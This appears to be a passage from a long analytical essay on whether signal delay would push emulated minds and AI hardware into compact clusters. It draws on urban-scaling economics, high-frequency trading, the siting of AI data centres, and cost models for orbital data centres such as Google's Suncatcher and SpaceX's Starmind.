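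A single mind has to be much more compact than a culture. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) quotes the physicist Frank Wilczek, who considers a computer that takes ten billion steps per second. Light travels only about 3 cm between steps, so he concludes that thinkers who want to be both quick and coherent will keep their technology small. Brains are less tightly synchronized, though. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg writes that signals between parts of the human brain can take up to a tenth of a second, about ten times as long as a neuron's shortest cycle. In 2012 he estimated that a human-type mind running at human speed could extend 300 km from its centre. Dividing that distance by the speed-up gives 300 metres for a kilo-em and 30 cm at a million times human speed, which is still large enough for Henson's cubes.

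An AI system with many more parts than a brain would run into this limit sooner. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) concludes more generally that an agent's size limits how fast it can respond, and therefore how much computing power it can use on any one decision before it has to act.

### Ways round the delay

Some readers of Henson's article hoped that quantum entanglement would carry messages faster than light. Others explained why it can't: measuring one of two entangled particles doesn't change the odds of any result at the other, so the person holding the other one learns nothing. The remaining options are to need fewer replies, to move closer, or to make better use of the wait. How much each one helps depends on the job. When each step has to wait for a reply to the last, the total is:

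clock time for a job = thinking time ÷ speed-up + number of replies × round-trip delay

Suppose two colleagues have a job that takes 1,000 subjective hours of thinking and 1,000 replies. Kilo-ems, which run at a thousand times human speed, would finish in an hour if they were in the same city. On opposite sides of Earth, with signals traveling at the speed of light, they would need about two minutes more. At a million times human speed, the same job would take 3.7 seconds in one city and 137 seconds across the world. The number of replies matters as much as the speed. If the kilo-ems needed a reply every subjective minute instead of every hour, the job would take more than three hours from opposite sides of Earth. If one kilo-em were on Earth and the other near the Sun, even the job with hourly replies would take over eleven days, long enough for an economy that doubles every month to grow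 by about 30%.

Running slower makes sense when delay already takes up most of the time. If the colleagues on opposite sides of Earth dropped from a million times human speed to 100,000 times, their job would take 169 seconds instead of 137, on about a tenth of the hardware. Slowing down also makes a voyage feel shorter. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) points out that a digital mind could hibernate and seem to arrive instantly. But slowing down doesn't bring the reply any sooner, so it doesn't help in a race against a team whose members are close together. Two ems who run at different speeds could meet by briefly changing speed, and Hanson suggests on Overcoming Bias that the slower one could move to faster hardware for the conversation.

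A mind can also work on something else while it waits for a reply. One of Henson's readers argued that people who think a thousand times faster could manage a thousand times as many projects. At a million times human speed, someone who thinks for an hour before each message to the far side of Earth then waits 37 hours for the answer. They would need about 38 projects to stay busy. This would suit an investor, a scientist running slow experiments or a manager of distant factories. It keeps expensive hardware in use, but it requires switching between tasks, and each project still takes as long as before.

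For work that needs constant discussion, such as a negotiation or a joint design, sending a copy of a mind to the other end may be better than exchanging messages. By the LessWrong essay's estimate, a mind would take ten seconds to cross the Atlantic. A reply across 6,000 km of fibre takes about 0.06 seconds, so sending a copy saves time once a job needs more than about 170 replies. Henson suggests leaving perhaps ten percent of a community's computers free for visiting copies. The copy and the original then have different experiences, so copying works poorly for a job that needs one person to know what is happening in both places. In the discussion that prompted Henson's 2024 post, Jason Resch imagined copying whole populations into local clusters, so that everyone had everyone else nearby. The LessWrong essay also proposed keeping a local copy of most of the internet.

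Engineers designing a mind from scratch could build it to need fewer replies. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion of minds spread around stars and black holes, where messages could take anywhere from minutes to years. The participants favoured a rule of "map locally, reduce rarely", meaning that each part does as much as it can alone and combines results with the others only when it has to. Fast local parts would do most of the thinking, and slower layers would set their goals. Sandberg likewise thinks a very large civilisation could act slowly as a whole while its members thought fast. The rule works well when many machines can search for solutions independently, but badly when each step depends on the last, and Curtis and colleagues concede that some of these designs are a poor fit for a single coherent mind.

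People already do something similar in space. *Space-to-Ground Communication for Columbus* analysed about half a year of conversations between astronauts in the European laboratory on the International Space Station and controllers on the ground. About 36% of the procedures studied required talking, and better instructions or equipment could have removed almost all of that need. But unplanned problems often made real-time conversation crucial. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* cites studies in which delays of 50 seconds or more hurt well-being, team cohesion and performance. Kilo-ems on opposite sides of Earth would face delays of that size. Training and technique may help, since the ESA researchers found that a therapist could use a method called Space Braiding to treat a crew member across a delay of five minutes each way.

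NASA expects crews far from Earth to handle urgent faults themselves and to send problems that can wait to the ground, because the ground will always have more experts. Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research*, also expect some of the ground team's duties to move to the crew. An em outpost could bring copies of the experts if it had the hardware to run them.

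## What proximity is worth in human cities

Nobody has measured the gains from clustering outside human cities, so Hanson takes his numbers from there. He assumes that a city with twice the population of another has about 10% more output, 21% more patents and 34% higher congestion costs per person. These are averages across cities that differ in more than size, and economists who account for those differences usually find a smaller benefit.

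The patent figure comes from urban scaling, a field that studies how cities change with size. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, a team that included the physicist Geoffrey West, fitted one formula to data from the United States, Europe and China:

city total = constant × population<sup>β</sup>

If β is 1, large and small cities have the same amount per person. If β is higher, doubling the population multiplies the amount per person by 2<sup>β−1</sup>. For patents in 331 American cities, β was 1.27, which gives the 21% increase in patents per person. Serious crime also grew faster than population. Road surface and electrical cable grew more slowly, because more people share them in a large city. For economic output, β ranged from 1.13 in Germany to 1.26 across the European Union, so output per person was 9% to 20% higher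 for each doubling.

Hanson's 10% is near the bottom of that range. Angel and Blei (2015), in *Commuting and the Productivity of American Cities*, found the same 10% across 347 American metropolitan areas, although population explained only 28% of the variation in output per person. Bettencourt (2013) proposed a theory that predicts a gain of about 12%, which he attributes to people having more contacts in big cities.

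The results depend on where researchers draw a city's edge. Goff's *Urban Scaling Reconsidered*, a review of the field's critics, describes a team that tried about 5,000 definitions of French cities. Road area per person tended to fall with population under narrow definitions and to rise under wide ones. In England and Wales, other researchers found no link between city size and most measures of income. But the pattern for output in the United States and Brazil held under a range of statistical tests.

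### Abler workers or better cities

Big cities attract educated and able people, who would earn more than average anywhere, so a raw comparison of wages between cities overstates the effect of city size. To correct for this, economists follow the same people as they move. If a worker's wage rises after moving to a larger city, lasting differences in ability between workers can't explain the rise.

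Wealth may also cause density, because a place with a good harbour or good government can become rich first and then attract people. Some economists therefore use only the differences in density that cities inherited from long ago, when the sources of wealth were different. Others compare American counties that won a large new factory with the runners-up. Duranton and Puga report that a real benefit from density remains under all these methods. They put its elasticity at 0.04, meaning that 1% more density raises productivity by about 0.04%, so doubling the density would add about 3%.

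*Are Big Cities Important for Economic Growth?* (Turner and Weil, 2025) collects estimates from well-known studies. The table shows three of them, converted to the wage gain for each doubling of city size. It also includes results from *Urban scaling and the regional divide* (Keuschnigg, Mutgan and Hedström, 2019), which uses Swedish population registers.

| Workers | Raw gain per doubling | Gain after correction |
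|---|---|---|
| France, 1976–98 | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Spain, 2004–09 | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| United States, about 1979–2020 | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| Sweden, men only | 5.8% | 2.0% to 3.5% |

Between a third and three quarters of the raw effect remains after correction. Keuschnigg and colleagues corrected the Swedish figures in two ways, which is why they are a range. They had records of 1.29 million men, including scores from an ability test for conscripts. When they allowed for education, experience, ability and type of job, 34% of the raw effect remained. When they followed men for up to ten years after a move to a larger labour market, 61% remained, partly because this method also counts what the men learned there.

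The Spanish and American researchers think most of the part they removed was learning, because workers in large and small cities start out much alike. In the Spanish study, workers got about half the benefit of a dense city as soon as they arrived. The other half built up with experience, and they kept it when they left. The raw figure may therefore be close to the true effect of living in a big city for humans. The two halves would work very differently for ems, because an employer can copy a mind that has already learned.

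The patent figure shrinks much further when measured per inventor. In Bettencourt and colleagues' data, the number of inventors grows with an exponent of 1.25, almost as fast as the number of patents, so an inventor in the larger city produces only about 1% more patents. The economist Enrico Moretti followed individual inventors and found a somewhat larger effect. Turner and Weil interpret his work as showing that doubling the number of inventors in the same field and area makes each about 4% more productive.

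Turner and Weil then calculated what US output would have been in 2010 if, from 1900 onwards, no city had become more productive by growing past a million people. They slowed invention to match, and output came out only 8% lower. With an elasticity of 0.12, three times their preferred value, the loss would be 17% even before counting slower invention. A rich economy can evidently do without most of the advantages of giant cities, though Hanson could reply that commuting prevents humans from using such cities fully.

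Comparing cities at one moment also doesn't show what happens as a city grows. Keuschnigg (2019), in *Scaling trajectories of cities*, tracked wages in 73 Swedish labour markets from 1990 to 2012 and found that the expected gains from growth were highly robust only in the dominant cities. The same pattern among ems would favour a few very large cities over many medium-sized ones.

### How close is close enough

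Some gains from proximity fade within a short walk. Turner and Weil cite work by Arzaghi and Henderson in which a difference of a few hundred metres in distance from existing firms strongly affected where a new firm chose to locate. They also cite Carlino and Kerr's calculation that the benefits of proximity fall about five times faster with distance for software firms than for metal fabricators.

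Chance meetings may explain part of this. Duranton and Puga describe a study by Atkin, Chen and Popov, who used smartphone data from workers at Silicon Valley technology companies to identify when workers from different firms were in the same place at the same time. They separated planned meetings from accidental ones. Firms in different industries cited each other's patents more when their workers had met by chance more often.

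Other gains reach much further. A labour market extends about as far as people will commute, and factories buy parts from other regions. Goff reports that one estimate of the French density effect fell from 0.027 to 0.02 when researchers allowed for benefits that spill over from neighbouring areas.

For humans, distance mostly means travel time. A colleague 500 metres away is several minutes' walk away, and one in the same tower may be a lift ride away. Duranton and Puga cite a finding that people in tall buildings typically spend 23 minutes a day waiting for and riding lifts. Kilo-ems could meet comfortably across 15 km, so the steep decline over a few hundred metres need not apply to them. Chance encounters are harder to replace, because someone would have to design virtual spaces where ems from rival firms bump into each other.

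### What a video call replaces

Cheap communication does not always reduce travel. Duranton and Puga describe a study of Swiss mobile phone records that used an overhaul of public transport to test whether shorter journeys affect who calls whom. People who could reach each other faster were more likely to talk by phone. People in dense areas found contacts who suited them better, though they didn't talk to more people overall.

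In *Urbanization and its Discontents*, Glaeser (2020) argues that meeting in person conveys tone, expression and body language that email leaves out, and that crowded places produce useful unplanned conversations. Duranton and Puga, who finished their survey under lockdown in 2020, wrote that they missed such conversations with colleagues. They also thought the lockdown had shown that many tasks can't be done from home.

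Some newer evidence suggests that remote work is weakest when people are creating something new. In a review of how AI might change cities, Goff describes a study by Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) of 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications. They found that remote teams were consistently less likely to achieve breakthroughs than teams in one place. People choose their own collaborators and projects, so distance may not explain the whole gap.

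Existing know-how seems easier to pass on at a distance. Goff cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) of about 5,000 customer support agents who received an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 14% on average and by 34% among novices, but hardly at all among experienced agents. The researchers think the assistant passed on what the best agents did, which novices might otherwise have learned from colleagues.

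Goff expects AI to weaken the pull of large cities, because people will be able to get expert knowledge without an expert nearby. The economic advantage of cities may already be shrinking. One corrected estimate puts the American urban wage premium, the extra pay in cities compared with rural areas, at 16.2% in 1950 and about 5% in 2010. An uncorrected estimate puts it above 35% in 2010, so the evidence for a decline depends on how well the correction works.

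Ems with near-perfect virtual reality would see expressions and hear tone as well as people in the same room do. If video calls fall short because they convey these poorly, remote teams of ems could do much better than remote teams of humans, as long as their members were close enough to avoid noticeable delay. The research on breakthroughs can't settle this, because it doesn't separate the effects of poor communication from those of missed chance encounters or different time zones.

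### What congestion takes away

There is good evidence that traffic, which ems would mostly escape, reduces the gains from density. *Poor mobility limits the productivity benefits of cities* (Burger and Ianchovichina, 2026) describes a study of 38,526 firms in 356 metropolitan areas across 80 developing countries. The researchers combined the firms' locations with travel speeds from more than 530 million simulated trips on Google Maps. Firms gained much less from density where traffic was slow, and rush-hour congestion eroded the gain about 2.5 times as much as poor roads did.

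Shops, restaurants and other local services suffered most, since their customers and workers have to reach them. Factories could hold stock, change delivery times or move to the outskirts. By analogy, the end of commuting would most help ems who sell their thinking to other ems. It would help firms that handle goods less, because trucks and robots would still share the streets.

The cost of congestion in a well-run city is less clear. Bettencourt and colleagues' main table has no figure for traffic, so Hanson's 34% must come from other research. *Urban Congestion Scaling Discrepancy Worldwide*, a preprint using 2025 data from 359 cities, reports instead that congestion grew more slowly than population. Its exponent of about 0.75 implies about 16% less congestion per person for each doubling of population.

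Total travel time rises only modestly as cities grow. Angel and Blei expected commutes to take 41% longer when an American city's population doubled, because the average distance across it would grow by 41%. The actual increase was 7%, since larger cities are denser, people find homes and jobs closer together, and commuters use faster roads. A 34% increase in delays could be consistent with this if delays were a small part of each journey. Duranton told Knowledge at Wharton that even in Bogotá the pure social cost of congestion was "actually pretty small".

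Commuting takes up people's time and also makes central housing more expensive. Duranton and Puga found that housing gets cheaper away from an American city's centre at the same rate as travel gets more expensive. People pay high central rents to avoid long journeys, so ending commuting would remove much of the reason for those rents. Ems would still pay more for central sites, but their cities would avoid one of the main pressures that limit human cities.

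### Which gains survive copying

*Quantitative Urban Economics* (Redding 2024) describes how commuting connects people within a city, while migration and trade in goods connect cities. Ems could commute and migrate by data transfer, so goods would be the main thing that still has to travel physically.

| Source of gain | What copying changes | What distance costs ems |
|---|---|---|
| Matching workers to jobs | An employer orders a copy of a suitable em | Time to transmit the mind |
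| Learning existing skills | An employer copies an em that has already learned | Time to transmit the mind |
| Creating ideas and designs together | Copies still have to exchange ideas with others | Signal delay |
| Sharing suppliers and repair services | Copies still need parts and working hardware | Time and cost of moving goods |
| Sharing power and cooling plants | Copies still need energy and produce heat | Longer cables and pipes |

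Matching workers to jobs would depend much less on location, because copies of one em specialist could work for a thousand firms in different cities. Employers would still have to find out which em suits a job, but they could do that by testing a copy.

Copying weakens the gain from learning even more. If it replaced everything workers learn from living in big cities, only the immediate half of the overall gain would remain, which is 1.5% per doubling in the Spanish study and 3.1% in the American one. Part of that half comes from better matching, which copying would weaken too. It would also matter less that able workers move to large cities, because any city could run copies of the best workers. These are reasons to start from the corrected figures, which are well below Hanson's 10%.

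However, firms may refuse to sell copies of their best-trained ems to rivals, just as they now guard trade secrets. Skills would then spread through conversation and changes of employer, so being close to rivals would remain valuable. A fast-growing economy would also make old skills obsolete sooner, so more of the value might lie in new ideas that nobody has had time to copy. Signal delay would directly slow the production of those ideas where it requires rapid discussion.

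The physical gains from clustering are the easiest to apply to ems or any other AI. A factory needs suppliers whether a human or a machine runs it, and an economy made largely of computers would depend heavily on chip plants, spare parts and cooling. Human data may understate how much such an economy would gain from sharing these, because most of the studies measure wages, and workers make up a large part of a human economy's costs.

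Shared suppliers also make it hard for a new location to get started. Duranton and Puga note that a firm may not want to move to a new site unless it expects others to follow. That would favour existing industrial regions on Earth over empty sites in orbit, even if both offered the same natural advantages. Copying AI workers would solve only part of this problem, because a large owner could send copies of a whole workforce to a new site at once but would still have to build the factories.

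Copying reduces some of the gains from clustering, and virtual meetings reduce some of the costs, so human evidence doesn't show whether em cities would be larger or smaller than ours. Hanson's argument holds only if the costs fall by more than the gains. That seems plausible if most ems do work that depends on rapid exchanges with many others, but doubtful if most work alone or in small copied teams.

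### Beyond the largest human city

Researchers don't know whether the gains continue even in today's biggest cities. Pan, a researcher MIT News interviewed about innovation in cities, said this was unknown for China's megacities, and suspected that Beijing's residents would have fewer social ties as it became harder to get around. His colleague Pentland said the usual gains don't appear in poor countries with bad transport, because people deal only with their own local group. Ems might avoid these transport problems, but nobody has seen how a city that large behaves without them.

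Hanson's community of a trillion ems is far larger than any city in the data. American metropolitan areas range from about 50,000 people to the 18.9 million of greater New York in 2010, which is between eight and nine doublings. Reaching a trillion would take almost sixteen more. If each doubling raised output per em by 10%, output per em would be about 4.5 times its level at New York's size. At 3% per doubling it would be about 1.6 times that level, and at 1.5% about 1.3 times.

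The urban scaling formula should be extended this far only with caution. When Bettencourt and colleagues used it to model a city whose growth is driven by its own rising output, the modeled population became infinite in a finite time. They concluded that a real city would run short of resources first, unless major innovations arrived at ever shorter intervals.

Duranton and Puga tentatively conclude that the net benefit of a city rises with size, levels off and then falls. The benefit is fairly flat near its peak, so a city somewhat above or below its best size loses little. Well beyond that size, the decline may be steep, especially if the city can't both spread outwards and build more densely. Fast ems would have trouble spreading outwards because of signal delay, and trouble building more densely because of waste heat.

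## Where AI hardware is built today and what orbit would cost

Trading firms pay heavily to put their computers a few kilometres closer to an exchange, because delay costs them money. AI companies pack their chips tightly inside each data centre, partly to reduce communication delay, but they choose the site mainly for its electricity. A few companies now plan to put AI hardware in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant.

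### What traders pay for microseconds

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell within millionths of a second of a price change. Futures on American share indexes trade in Chicago, while funds that track the same indexes trade on exchanges in New Jersey. When the price moves in Chicago, offers in New Jersey are briefly out of date. Only the first firm to act on the news can trade at the old price.

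In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable along a straighter route between the two markets, at a cost of about $300 million. It cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, as Budish, Cramton and Shim recount in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Microwave links soon cut the round trip to less than nine milliseconds, because radio waves travel faster through air than light does through glass. The price gaps that traders could profit from typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but a typical gap was worth about as much in both years. Firms kept paying for faster connections because their rivals were doing the same.

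Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used London Stock Exchange records that included failed orders and so showed who lost each race as well as who won. They found about one race a minute in the shares of each of the largest companies. The winner was most often 5 to 10 microseconds ahead, the time a signal takes to travel one to two kilometres through glass fibre. Trading firms therefore rent space for their servers inside the exchange's data centre, where some exchanges give every tenant a cable of the same length.

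The people who design the trading programs mostly stayed in Manhattan, Chicago or London, and only the machines that send the orders had to move. An em firm could split up the same way, with a small team where delay loses money and everyone else where rents are lower. The traders' spending on speed is therefore only weak evidence that whole firms or economies would crowd together.

### Close together inside a site, far apart between sites

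To train a large AI model, engineers divide the work among thousands of chips. Each chip uses its share of the data to calculate how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that the model learns during training. The chips then average their results and start the next step together, so a slow connection delays them all. Chips that work on different parts of one calculation exchange results many times within a step, so they have to be even closer together, often in the same rack.

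These exchanges already influence the shape of buildings. In *Infinite scale* (2025), its account of a new AI data centre near Atlanta, Microsoft calls the speed of light a key bottleneck. The company built the centre on two floors so that racks could be close together vertically as well as horizontally, which shortens the cables between them. Each rack uses about 140 kilowatts, and liquid carries the heat away. The building resembles a small version of Hanson's tall, hot and densely packed city.

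Between sites, bandwidth usually matters much more than delay. Suppose two sites are training a model with a trillion parameters and have to exchange two bytes of corrections per parameter after every step, or two terabytes in total. A 100-gigabit-per-second link would take 160 seconds to send them. If the sites are 1,000 km apart, the signal's travel time adds only 0.005 seconds.

Builders can respond by laying more cable. Microsoft connected the Atlanta centre to another in Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 km away, so that the two could work on the same training run. Researchers have also found ways to send less data. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard and colleagues (2025) let each group of chips train alone for many steps and then share its changes a piece at a time while training continued. On models of up to a few billion parameters, this matched the quality of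 ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a ten-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents. The machines spent 96% of their time computing when all of them were in the United States, and 83% when they were spread across the world. The largest models have far more parameters, so training them this way might lose more time. But the results so far suggest that training over long distances is slower but still possible.

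Inference is easier to spread out. In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), the research organisation Forethought points out that each request to a finished model is independent of the others, so separate machines can answer them without communicating. The machines can also be far from users. A round trip through fibre between New York and Abilene, Texas, the site of a large OpenAI campus, takes about 25 milliseconds, too short for a chatbot's users to notice.

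### Why sites follow electricity

Electricity is much harder to get than a fast connection. Forethought reports that connecting to the grid takes as long as five years in many parts of the United States. AI companies have responded by generating their own power. xAI, which SpaceX has since bought, reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation in Memphis and had its data centre there running in 122 days. OpenAI and Oracle ordered large turbines for their campuses in Texas.

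Forethought's cost figures help explain why companies are in a hurry. The chips and other computer hardware for one gigawatt of AI computing cost about $25.6 billion and stay useful for roughly five years. Leaving them idle for a year would therefore waste about $5.1 billion, or $14 million a day. All the other costs of a grid-connected site, including electricity, come to $12 billion over the five years. A company can therefore accept expensive power or a site far from its users if that lets it start sooner.

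Permits and neighbours also cause delays. Forethought cites an industry tracker's estimate that local resistance had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of American projects by mid-2025. This favours places with spare power, few objectors or a government keen to attract investment, none of which depends on the distance to other AI sites.

Some kinds of computing still give companies a reason to build data centres close together. Amazon keeps the data centres in each of its cloud regions within 100 km of one another, so that a database can confirm a change in two places with only about a millisecond of signal delay. Northern Virginia became the world's largest concentration of data centres partly because many internet networks already met there. Data centres built later benefited from the cables, contractors and trained workers that earlier ones had attracted, an effect urban economists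 call sharing.

The locations of the newest AI sites, however, are evidence against a simple version of the delay argument. Companies have scattered gigawatt projects across Texas, Tennessee, Louisiana and other states with available power. If they placed a high value on short delays between sites, they would accept long queues for power in order to build next to one another. Training requires chips to be close together within a building or campus, but companies do not yet have a comparable reason to build campuses close together.

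### Copies, tools and conversation

Present AI systems are more tolerant of distance than emulations would be. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, each working on a different request. Employers could copy emulations too, but each would need its own simulation of a whole brain. Copies of an AI model can share chips, which read the model's parameters from memory once and use them for many requests at the same time.

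Sharing chips in this way produces a lot of work cheaply, but each answer arrives no sooner. To deliver an answer faster, the operator has to serve fewer requests at once, which raises the cost of each word. AI companies therefore face a trade-off between speed and cost at much lower speeds than Hanson expects for ems, and they have less reason to run a model as fast as possible when nobody needs the answer quickly.

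Sharing chips also reduces the capacity wasted by waiting. While one copy waits for a reply, the chips can work on other requests, and the owner loses only the use of the memory that holds the unfinished job. An em's owner could lend out its hardware in a similar way, but would first have to store the state of an entire brain and load another. For present AI, the main drawback of delay is that the job finishes later.

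The speed of such a system relative to a human depends on the measure used. A model that writes 100 words a second produces words about 40 times faster than a person ordinarily speaks. By Hanson's limit for comfortable conversation, it could be up to 375 km from its partner, compared with 15 km for a kilo-em. The comparison is loose, because pauses don't feel awkward to the model, but it suggests that today's speeds would not require a compact city.

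Much of an AI system's waiting happens outside conversation. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as search engines or programs that test its code. If an agent uses tools 1,000 times and each use takes ten seconds, it spends almost three hours on tools. Putting all the tools on the far side of the world would increase that time by only 2%, because signals through ordinary fibre would add about 0.2 seconds to each use, or a little over three minutes in total.

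Signal delay would matter more if the tools became faster. If each use took ten milliseconds, the same 1,000 uses would take ten seconds in all, but the distant agent would still wait more than three minutes for signals. Its owner would then have a strong reason to put the agent and its tools in the same place, though that place could be an isolated data centre. Only agents that need tools, data or decisions from a great many others would gain from a city-sized cluster.

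### Sunlight, mass and the price of launch

AI sites are built where electricity is available, so cheap enough power in orbit could move them there. Forethought's model, published in May 2026, compares the cost of one gigawatt of AI computing over five years in three cases on Earth and three in orbit. The main attraction of orbit is that a solar panel produces three to five times as much energy there as at a good site on the ground.

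That figure combines two advantages. In a dawn–dusk orbit, a satellite follows the line between day and night, so its panels face the Sun almost all the time. Forethought assumes they work 95% of the time, against 28% to 32% for panels on the ground, which lose output to night, cloud and low sun. Sunlight above the atmosphere is also about 36% stronger than the standard engineers use to rate panels on Earth. Together, these advantages give a panel in orbit between 4 and 4.6 times as much energy as one on the ground.

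A solar array like those on SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites would weigh 17.6 kg and cost about $1,200 before launch for each kilowatt it supplied continuously for five years. These figures include spare capacity, because the cheap cells lose about 8% of their output each year in orbit. The cheapest off-grid system in the model, which combines solar panels and batteries with a gas turbine, costs $5,590 per kilowatt. The array in orbit is therefore cheaper if launching it costs less than about $4,400, or $250 per kilogram. At the price Forethought gives for May 2026, about $1,500 per kilogram, launch alone would cost more than $26,000.

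A whole data centre needs a lower launch price, because the servers, radiators and structure have to be launched as well. Forethought finds that orbit could match the cost of a well-planned site on the ground at a launch price of about $100 per kilogram, a fifteenth of the May price. The table gives its cost totals for five years, with and without the $25.6 billion for computer hardware that every case includes.

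| Case | Total per gigawatt | Everything except computer hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, off-grid, solar and batteries | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Ground, off-grid, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
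| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Even the best case in orbit is only 18% cheaper than the best case on the ground, because computer hardware makes up most of the cost in both places. The orbital case also assumes that engineers cut the equipment's mass by more than half. If computer hardware fell to half its present price, the choice of site would matter more, and the best case in orbit would be about 27% cheaper.

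Forethought's cost estimate for orbital data centres includes nothing for delay. This is reasonable for inference, where a few milliseconds to reach the ground hardly matter. An owner of kilo-ems in orbit would have to include the cost of delay if they constantly had to deal with others on the ground.

### How often a rocket has to fly

The launch price depends mostly on how many times SpaceX can reuse Starship, its largest rocket, which has a booster and an upper stage that reaches orbit. Forethought assumes that each rocket costs $90 million to build. If SpaceX threw both stages away after one flight, the cost would be about $475 per kilogram. Using each booster ten times would lower it to about $228, and using both stages ten times would lower it to $93. At 25 flights each, it would be about $51. SpaceX has already flown some boosters of its smaller Falcon rocket that many times.

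These are SpaceX's costs, and other companies would have to pay whatever it charged. Forethought thinks SpaceX could be the only provider of cheap heavy launches for several years. Orbital data centres might then become profitable for SpaceX well before they did for its rivals. SpaceX might also build them at a loss for a time to secure the market.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, 1,095 launches put about four gigawatts of computing into orbit, or 3.7 megawatts per launch. If each rocket carries 150 tonnes, a gigawatt of computing would weigh about 41,000 tonnes. Launching it at $1,500 per kilogram would cost about $62 billion, more than twice the cost of the computers.

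### No technician within reach

On the ground, a technician can replace a broken chip within hours. Forethought cites a Meta cluster of 16,384 chips that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Nobody can make such repairs cheaply in orbit, so a failed chip leaves its share of the solar panels, radiators and structure without work to do. The model assumes that 9% of the remaining chips fail each year:

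share still working after five years = 0.91<sup>5</sup> ≈ 62%

Forethought therefore adds 38% to the cost of launch and of everything in orbit except the chips. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, this adds about $2.6 billion per gigawatt. The figure is one of the few estimates of what a computing site loses by being far from repair services. Being near them is a physical gain from clustering that would remain even if workers could be copied.

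The surcharge may be too high for an owner who can let capacity decline, because only about 20% of the computing is missing on average over the five years, less than the final figure suggests. It could also be too low, because nobody knows how quickly large numbers of chips would fail in orbit. Google exposed one of its AI chips to radiation and found no permanent failures at about twenty times the dose expected over five years, but the chip's memory began to show irregularities at less than three times the expected dose.

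Heat is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. A satellite has to radiate its heat as infrared light, and the amount a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so warm radiators shed much more heat than cold ones. By Forethought's figures, a square metre of panel at 40°C could shed 866 watts from its two sides, after subtracting the sunlight and warmth it absorbs. Shedding one gigawatt would take a little over one square kilometre of panel.

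Forethought expects radiators to account for about 2% to 4.5% of the total cost, but that estimate depends on panels far lighter than any flown at this scale. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, while Forethought assumes 175 to 360. With the station's technology, cooling would add $3.5 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, enough to make orbit more expensive than the ground again.

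Limited bandwidth between satellites is another obstacle to training. Forethought says that today's laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometres, far less than a large training run requires. It therefore expects the first orbital data centres to handle mainly inference. Satellites could answer separate requests well even if they rarely exchanged data.

### Google's tight formation

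Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, would put the company's AI chips on satellites in a dawn–dusk orbit. Google hopes to overcome the bandwidth problem by flying the satellites close together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a nearby satellite catches more of its light and can receive more data. Forethought reports that links of one to two terabits per second may be possible between satellites a kilometre or less apart. At two terabits per second, the two terabytes of corrections in the earlier example would take eight seconds to transfer instead of 160.

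Google's published design has 81 satellites in a formation about two kilometres across, and the company planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. Operators would have to keep the satellites in position and the lasers precisely aimed while the formation circled Earth. The startup Starcloud instead wants to attach modules of about 40 megawatts each to a central structure, so that cables could connect them, but nobody has yet assembled anything like it in space.

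Both designs support the claim that computers that work closely together will cluster, even in orbit. But they would cluster mainly because of bandwidth, and could do so anywhere with enough sunlight, so neither design strengthens the case for staying on Earth's surface.

### SpaceX's licence and its rocket

SpaceX has the largest plans. On 30 January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to a million data centre satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Lasers would connect the satellites to each other and to the Starlink network, which would relay data to the ground. SpaceX also asked the FCC to exempt it from the usual deadlines for building a constellation.

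The FCC approved the system, now called Starmind, on 25 November. *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (Riley, 2026) reports that the licence covers six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 km. The regulator accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for orbits below 600 km, and the company must submit a final plan before putting satellites any higher. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040, or it will lose the licence. Amazon, which has a competing satellite business, had called the proposal "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan".

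SpaceX unveiled its first design, AI1, in June. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes a 150-kilowatt solar-powered satellite, about as much power as one rack in Microsoft's Atlanta centre uses. A gigawatt would take about 6,700 of these satellites. According to Riley, AI1 will carry an Nvidia rack adapted for space, and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, says it could reach orbit as early as the third quarter of 2027.

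Starship has made progress since Forethought published its model. David (2026) reports in *SpaceX Report* that it reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026 and released 26 Starlink satellites. On the next flight, in November, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the returning Ship after 14 orbits. The booster exploded over the Gulf of Mexico on the same flight, according to Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026).

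To reuse a stage, SpaceX must fly it again after catching it. Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, notes that the company has reflown boosters twice but has not yet shown that it can refly either stage quickly. Low launch prices depend on quick, routine reflights with few repairs in between. Musk's target is 10,000 launches a year by 2030, more than one an hour.

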